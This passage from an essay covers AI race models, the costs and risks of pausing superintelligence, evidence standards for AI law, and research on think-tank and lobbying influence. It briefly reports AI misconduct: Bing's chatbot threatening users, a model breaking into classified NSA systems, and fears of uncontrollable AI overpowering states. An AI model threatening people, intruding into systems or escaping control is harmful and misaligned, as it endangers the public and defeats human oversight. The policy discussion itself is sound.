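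A country that is behind is harder to persuade to join a mutual pause, because pausing leaves it almost no chance of winning. *C* may have to reach about 4.2 before it will join. The modellers say that more countries in the race would probably also make restraint harder. Their "pause" is closer to a careful slowdown than to a permanent ban, because someone still wins safely in the end.

The model also has each country choose only once, whereas real governments can change course every year. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with many rounds, in which the unsafe choice always earns more in the current round. Without any risk of disaster, two reckless players earn 2 points each per round and two careful players earn only 1 each. Once a player's accumulated risk can exceed about 13%, two careful players do better over the whole game,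 but each still has a short-term incentive to make the unsafe choice in every round. A government that sincerely supports a treaty might therefore still have a reason to break it each year.

### When winning is dangerous too

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself, because it assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished, and might judge that they could keep the war limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The winner's citizens would also be in danger, because the company or officials in control of the system could overpower everyone else in the country.

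Such dangers can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if leaders think a loss of control would be no worse than a safe win would be good. In the *C* = 1 half of the table, a country gains only 0.07 by racing against a rival that pauses. If the expected harm to the racing country from war or a coup is greater than that, it does better to pause as long as its rival does.

A government may build superintelligence even if it knows the danger. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the world, outcomes it considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds it to face the lower risk. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, even though the technology would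 be just as dangerous.

Leaders' beliefs matter a great deal, and Trump's statements have shifted. In mid-September he called the industry's warnings "a hoax". On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in China, he said superintelligence "may be too super" and that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on the same day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believed in joint guardrails but also saw a lead as its best defence would keep racing until it had an agreement it trusted.

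### What a delay would cost

Castro objects to the Sanders bill on the grounds that better AI could speed up medical research. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would halve that, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would then be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The 20-year halt in "A Narrow Path" would have to cut it by about 7 points.

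Supporters of a ban can dispute the assumption that medicine would improve so quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) opposes making a slowdown the main defence against AI's dangers, but points out that clinical trials take years even if AI finds drugs quickly. Hospitals have trouble with much simpler systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. If trials and hospitals are the main obstacle, a delay would cause fewer deaths than the calculation suggests.

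Economists also ask whether risk builds up with time or with progress. If each advance in AI brings its own danger, slowing down does not add to the total risk, and it helps if researchers learn more about safety between advances. If the world is already in a dangerous situation that better AI would end, each year of delay adds risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on work that makes this distinction and adds a complication for compute caps in particular. In its model, safety research and AI development draw on the same computing power, so a rule that rationed it for both could slow the work meant to make it safe to resume development.

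### Power for inspectors and power for winners

Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case against strict limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They object to restrictions that come before any demonstrated harm, fall on people who have not caused it, or bypass normal democratic procedure. They also expect such restrictions to grow, because the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months, whereas nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government would have to control openly released models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps the movements of researchers. They challenge supporters to say where in this sequence they would stop.

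The MIRI draft would even track researchers and ban whole areas of research. Its drafters consider these measures less dangerous than the power a company or government would gain by winning the race. Katzke and Futerman add that a state rushing to develop superintelligence would probably do so in secret, giving the public no say in its use. An inspectorate, by contrast, works under published rules that courts and legislators can change, though this protection is much weaker in a country without independent courts.

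Government controls prompted by a technology can be temporary or lasting. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which terrorists used widely and which helped bring about lasting federal surveillance. An end date would make a rollback more likely, but neither ControlAI's proposed ban nor Sanders and Casar's includes one.

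### Whether a pause stores up a jump

A long halt could also fail suddenly. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments relied mainly on keeping powerful AI out of reach, one discovery that made training much cheaper could spread it widely before anyone had prepared. Even a pause that ended on schedule might cause trouble, because factories would have kept making chips and researchers would have kept improving their methods, so the first company to resume could make several years' progress at once.

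One objection to a pause on large training runs is that chips and research advances would build up in the meantime, allowing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by restricting research and chip production as well as training, but the limits on research and chips are the most intrusive parts of their plan. A pause limited to large training runs would interfere far less with people's lives but allow the biggest jump afterwards. Scher and colleagues also concede that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

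Governments could instead lift the limits in stages. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who found that a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn gives the best worst-case guarantee. Amodei's ability thresholds follow similar logic. Such a system would let some new models through every year, so it would suit people who want to slow the race better than people who want to end it.

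### Whether the law should wait for proof

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Narayanan, argued in 2024 that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Their argument is strongest against criminal penalties such as the life sentences in ControlAI's draft.

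Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that industries have often used such demands to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The three researchers also found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. A general note that some affiliations were missing was later added to the article.

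Companies also hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

The tobacco comparison is only partly apt. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to cancer, and the industry was disputing existing results. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so a person can ask for more evidence in good faith. But conclusive proof that people can lose control of such a system would come only when they had lost it, so a legislator who insists on that proof has in effect decided not to act beforehand.

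Evidence about earlier steps is easier to get, and it has changed quickly. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* still described runaway machine intelligence as an idea that serious researchers had largely dropped. Within a year, AISI was warning the prime minister about AI that builds better AI. The break-ins of summer 2026 added to the evidence, though they did not show that a model could resist people determined to stop it.

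Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and admit outside assessors. They do not conclude that governments should ban superintelligence, and they say a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind of rule, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to hurry with the second kind, because those rules produce the missing evidence. By this standard, the register of computing suppliers in ControlAI's draft is easy to justify now, while its life sentences are much harder to justify. When Casper and colleagues reviewed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Britain had met only one of their fifteen goals, by setting up AISI.

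Legislators may wait to impose limits. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater said it might take AI "killing people" before anyone tried to curb it.

### Resilience instead of limits

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. After the first internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies mainly responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at issuing fixes, rather than by restricting computers. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. Such defences are spread across society, so one failure does not disable them all.

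Governments neglect disaster preparation because it needs legislation, money and many agencies, while an order to a few AI companies needs only a president. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that organisations invest too little in preparation because each bears the cost of its own investment while everyone shares the benefit.

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it gains abilities that even its developers did not expect. If he is right, defenders would have to prepare for attacks they could not predict. Defenders might also be too slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think human organisations will change more slowly than AI improves, and that must apply to hospitals and power companies trying to defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out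 that attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. According to Miotti, the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defenders can use such a model to find security holes first, but people still have to approve and install the repairs.

The case for resilience is most convincing for attacks by criminals and hostile states, because a society can recover from them. It might not recover from an attack by an AI system that could defeat its army and police. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that self-improving AI will lead to such a system, so their priorities make sense given their view of the future. Governments could also combine resilience with limits. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to a new model for a few months may help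 if defenders use the time.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better information could settle some of these disputes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the first papers the agents produced. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed seems to suggest the opposite. Both results can be right if agents mainly speed up work that people direct, and repeated tests would show how long that remains true. Whether China would keep an agreement is also a question of fact, but Washington might have to act before it knew the answer.

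Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. The value of *C* in the race model depends partly on how much worse extinction is than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton said it was better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "the final curtain on mankind". Someone who thinks life under a foreign dictatorship is as bad as extinction would set *C* at 0, and racing would then be the better choice under the model. The calculation about delay changes just as much if it includes people not yet born, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a pause would only postpone some benefits.

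The two sides also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Browne and the other signatories of the Statement want developers to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, while Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to justify restrictions before imposing them. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which mistake a society should prefer to make.

The two camps are much closer on openness. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both support, and note that the federal government had not yet taken concrete action on any of them.

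## What research says about the influence of think tanks and advocacy groups

Supporters and opponents of binding limits both regularly send governments reports, draft bills and briefings, and both have reasons to say that these influence policy. Political scientists have tried for decades to check such claims. They know a good deal about whose evidence officials use and which kinds of proposal succeed, but much less about whether a particular document changed a decision.

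### Why influence is hard to measure

To measure a group's influence, researchers would need to know what officials would have done without it. They cannot observe that, so they usually compare officials who heard from the group with officials who did not. This comparison is rarely fair, because groups mostly approach officials who already agree with them.

Suppose an advocacy group briefs 100 legislators, 60 of whom would have voted for its bill anyway, and 65 vote for it. The group has changed five votes. If only 30% of the legislators it did not brief vote for the bill, comparing the briefed and unbriefed legislators would suggest that the briefings raised support by 35 percentage points, when they raised it by 5.

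*Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord's study of public pressure on American agencies, suggests that groups decide whether to run a campaign partly based on how they expect their lobbying to go. Campaigning will therefore look useless if groups save it for hopeless fights, and powerful if they use it in fights they are already winning.

Policy changes usually have several causes acting at once. The break-ins of summer 2026, for example, alarmed officials whom campaigners were already briefing. Successes also get more publicity than failures, because groups need to show donors results and few report the meetings that achieved nothing.

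### Counting citations

Citations are the easiest sign of influence to count. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) maps the citations among about 2 million policy documents published between 1998 and 2021 by more than 200 American think tanks and 100 government organisations.

When government bodies cited "science-based" policy documents, defined as those that cited at least one scientific publication, they cited think tanks most often. When they cited other policy documents, they mostly cited those of other government bodies. The contrast was especially strong in Congress.

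Congressional committees also cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Documents that used science were less partisan, mainly because they cited more work from organisations without a clear ideology, such as RAND.

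A citation shows that someone used a report, but not that the report changed the decision. A committee may decide first and look for support afterwards, or cite a report to reject it. When a new party takes over a committee, the committee starts citing different research even though the existing research is the same, which suggests that committees often decide first.

Citation counts also miss a lot of influence. Kim and colleagues point out that influence can work through private briefings, lobbying, the media and people who move between jobs, none of which necessarily leaves a citation. They also measure the use of science generously, counting a document with a single scientific citation the same as a thorough review. Their data end in September 2021, before anyone had drafted the proposals described here.

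### Following issues to their outcome

Another method is to pick a set of issues, record what each side wants and track what happens. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues did this for 98 issues in Washington in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving busier ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The issues ranged from famous disputes, such as trade with China, to obscure ones, such as payments to social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

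| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Most attempts to change policy failed, even though more of the competing sides favored change than the status quo. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Campaigns were also long. On 62 of the issues, people had been lobbying before the two-year period in which the researchers picked up the issue, and continued after it ended.

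Money made little difference. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won on 47%. This is partly because rich groups often faced other rich groups, and partly because they often worked with poor ones, as when telephone companies recruited consumer groups to help them fight a tax. One side had a large advantage on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy won on six of the seven issues where they had that advantage, while challengers got some change on five of the twelve where they had it.

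The president's position mattered far more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Advocates of change had a 24% chance of success if the administration did not oppose them, and a 6% chance if it did. These estimates rest on few cases, since the administration pushed for change on only 12 issues and defended existing policy on 18. Presidents may also choose issues on which they expect to win.

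A ban on superintelligence is at a disadvantage because it would change existing policy and because the governments in Washington and London oppose it. But AI companies that want Congress to override state laws are also asking for a change, and their opponents can win just by preventing a vote. The companies' larger budgets may help them less than the spending figures suggest.

The study has important gaps. The authors acknowledge that existing policy may already reflect victories that rich groups won in earlier decades. Money may also help keep some ideas off the agenda. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (2015), a follow-up on the same issues, found that businesses did much better than other groups when nobody opposed them. Any law on superintelligence would draw opposition, but a company might still win an unopposed change to a technical definition.

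Historians' accounts are more favorable to campaigners. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that when historians credit an interest group with a major change in American policy, it is often an advocacy group that claims to represent the public, even though business groups are far more numerous. This can be true even if most campaigns fail, because historians start with the laws that passed and ask who helped, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues started with attempts to change policy. A campaign group that cites only the historians therefore omits similar campaigns that failed.

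### Tracing copied text

Researchers can also check whether bills copy a group's wording. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is useful to study this way because it exists largely to write model bills. Companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft them together, and the legislators then introduce them in their own states.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used a leaked scorecard on which ALEC recorded its successes in 1995. The scorecard listed 231 enactments, including 21 in Virginia. Because ALEC might have exaggerated, Hertel-Fernandez checked the claims for ten states and matched nearly all of them to actual laws.

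The bills were enacted most often where legislators were short of time and help. The statistical model predicted 14 enactments in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two where they spent the most. It also predicted more enactments under conservative state governments, with eight for the most conservative and three for the most liberal.

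Individual legislators with less staff also relied more on ALEC. Those without a senior committee post took about 17% of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more such posts, who had more staff. Among the most conservative legislators, the gap was much wider, at 35% compared with 10%. Lack of staff made little difference to the most liberal legislators, who did not want ALEC's bills.

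These are correlations from a single year, and Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that they cannot show what the legislators would have done without ALEC. A conservative state might have cut the same taxes in a bill it wrote itself. ALEC also had no rival of similar size on the left, so the study cannot show whether a well-funded opponent would have cancelled out its advantage.

Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin later automated the search for copied text in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, comparing nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. Journalists at USA Today and the Arizona Republic found about 10,000 state bills that copied model legislation from various groups. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the journalists' method caught only nearly identical wording, so it missed bills that reworded a borrowed idea. Tommy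 Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and call them his own.

Copied text is strong evidence of where a bill came from but weaker evidence of influence, because most copied bills fail too. ALEC claimed that legislators introduced 826 of its bills in 2009 and that 115, about one in seven, became law.

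### Help for legislators who already agree

ALEC gives no money to election campaigns, yet legislators use its bills. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes lobbying as help with legislators' work, which could explain this and much other lobbying.

One older theory holds that lobbyists buy votes with campaign money, and another that they persuade legislators with information. The evidence fits neither theory well. One careful study of American farm bills found that farm groups had "bought" votes for only about $180 each in extra donations, a price almost anyone could pay. And if lobbyists mainly wanted to persuade, they should spend most of their time on undecided legislators, but they concentrate on their allies.

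Hall and Deardorff point out that legislators care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft amendments and advice on tactics reduces the work needed to pursue one of those issues, so the legislator does more about it without having changed their mind. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, which adds to what the recipient was already willing to spend.

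On this theory, lobbying should affect what legislators do more than what they believe. Researchers who look only at votes would miss most of the effect, because lobbyists' help goes into speeches, questions, amendments and persuading colleagues. ControlAI's work with sympathetic peers fits this well. But the ally's power limits what the help can achieve. A group can double the number of speeches a backbencher gives and still be no closer to a law if ministers control the timetable.

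The theory may fit superintelligence less well than farm subsidies, because most legislators have long had views on farm subsidies, while many had no settled view on superintelligence until somebody briefed them. Baroness Ritchie's account of what she learned from ControlAI's briefings sounds more like persuasion. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion happens but think the conditions for it are uncommon. A researcher would have to record legislators' views both before and after their first briefing to find out how common persuasion is on this issue.

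### Whose comments change a rule

After a legislature passes a law, an agency often has to fill in the details. When an American agency has taken comments on a draft rule, researchers can compare the draft with the final version and see whose requests the changes match. The draft gives them a clearer starting point than most bills do.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that business comments had an important influence on the final rules, while other comments did not. That influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. The Center for Progressive Reform, apparently describing the same research, gives the business share of all comments as 57%.

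Earlier studies had found little sign that business groups have an advantage over public interest groups, but some later ones support the idea. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 rules during review by the White House budget office. They found that a rule was more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied the office, but found no such effect when only public interest groups had. Public interest groups may do better if they work with unlikely partners. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

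Some of the influence attributed to written comments may come from other contacts with officials. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes a study of 90 federal rules on toxic substances, in which companies submitted most of the detailed comments and also dominated informal meetings with officials. If an agency changed a rule as a company had asked, the meeting may have influenced the agency more than the comment. Companies may also ask mainly for changes that they know the agency is considering.

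An agency's reply to a comment is a poor guide to whether the comment changed the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court, by showing that they considered every serious objection.

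This research will matter more if Congress passes a law on frontier AI, because both the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar bill would leave many details to agency rules. Campaigners who won in Congress would then face rulemaking, where this evidence suggests businesses have their clearest advantage.

### Public opinion and the affluent

Campaigners often point to polls instead of claiming influence. In a well-known 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whether American policy follows public opinion. They took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, estimated how much people at different incomes supported each change, and recorded whether the government made it within four years.

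Gilens and Page found that the views of affluent people and of organised interest groups both predicted whether the government changed policy. After accounting for these, they found that the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time, which is further evidence that existing policy is hard to change.

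Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the two groups' opinions were so similar that the statistical method could have missed influence by ordinary citizens.

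Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no influence of their own. This is true by definition, but the data contain few cases that could show which group officials were following. Neither side's results suggest that a poll showing 64% support for delaying superintelligence would be enough to produce a law, but they do not rule out that public backing could make it easier for a minister who already wants to act.

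### What researchers have found about AI

Research on AI lobbying is recent and mostly describes who took part. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak rules or none. The interviews are a useful record of expert opinion before companies greatly increased their political spending, but they do not measure what the companies achieved.

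Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial responses to 40 American consultations related to AI and extracted the sources each response cited. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in responses of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies win AI consultations by overwhelming officials with technical material. Companies may still have influence, because officials could give more weight to a short comment from OpenAI than to a long one from a university. The researchers left out attachments shorter than two pages and comments from mass campaigns, so the results describe organised commenters much better than ordinary citizens.

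Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three consultations on AI and found little sign that officials had responded to the public. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. The American consultation, in 2024, asked about models whose weights anyone can download, and about three-quarters of the responses came from individuals. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that policymakers are "not really listening". That goes somewhat further than their evidence, because officials who gave little account of how they had used the comments may still have used them. That summer the American agency decided not to recommend restrictions on open models for the time being. Many commenters had wanted this decision, but the agency might have made it without them.

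### The gaps in Europe and Washington

The European Union's AI Act attracted heavy lobbying, and there seems to be no good study of how much the lobbying changed it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists some of those who tried to influence the law, including large technology companies, the German open-source group LAION, and President Macron, who wanted exemptions that would help the French developer Mistral.

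Documents that TIME published in June 2023 come closer to showing an effect. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that they should not treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in 2023 left out earlier wording that would have done so. OpenAI may have helped to remove that wording, but Google and Microsoft had argued for the same change, and the final law still regulated general-purpose models by setting separate duties for their providers.

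The code of practice that explains those duties would be easier to study, because its drafters published several versions before the final one in July 2025. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the drafting involved more than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society over nine months, and critics complained near the end that leading American developers had privileged access. A researcher could check which requests appeared in each new version and whether they came from companies with that access.

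The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is much harder to study in this way. The White House received more than 10,000 responses before it published the plan in July 2025, but it never published a draft. Researchers can count how many of the plan's measures resemble recommendations in the responses, but with that many responses, almost any measure will resemble several. No published study seems to have shown which responses changed the plan.

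### Testing a briefing

An experiment would solve the problem of groups choosing their audience. The closest example is a 2023 study of American state legislators by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. A think tank emailed more than 7,000 legislators about AI policy. The researchers randomly chose who received a story about AI and who received expert information, then tracked who followed the links. The stories worked about as well as the expert information. However, following a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the emails were not about banning superintelligence.

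No published experiment or survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to test how legislators respond to briefings on the risks of advanced AI. A campaign group could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. If it planned to brief 200 legislators over two years, it could randomly choose 100 to brief in the first year, compare the two groups at the end of that year, and then brief the other 100.

Comparing briefed legislators with the half still waiting for a briefing would give rough results. If 20% of the waiting half supported a bill, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if support among briefed legislators reached about 38%. Legislators also talk to one another, so some in the waiting half would hear the arguments anyway. The comparison would still be much fairer than a growing list of supporters, which has no comparison group.

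### A test for claims of influence

Readers can ask six questions about a claim that a report changed policy. Good answers to the first two show only that something changed and that the report came before the change.

1. **Which decision changed?** It should be possible to point to a clause, a vote, a budget or an order. A debate or a friendly speech is not enough.
2. **Did the people who made the decision have the report in time?** Dated meetings, emails or citations can show this.
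3. **What had they planned to do before they saw it?** An earlier draft or a manifesto may contain the same idea.
4. **Does the decision contain anything peculiar to the report?** An unusual phrase or number is better evidence than a popular idea such as safety testing. A copied mistake is better still, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same one independently.
5. **What else could explain the change?** Other groups may have asked for the same thing, or an accident or an election may have intervened. It helps to know what similar officials did without the report.
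6. **Who says the report made the difference?** The group that wrote it has a reason to claim credit. An official who admits to having planned something else is a much better witness.
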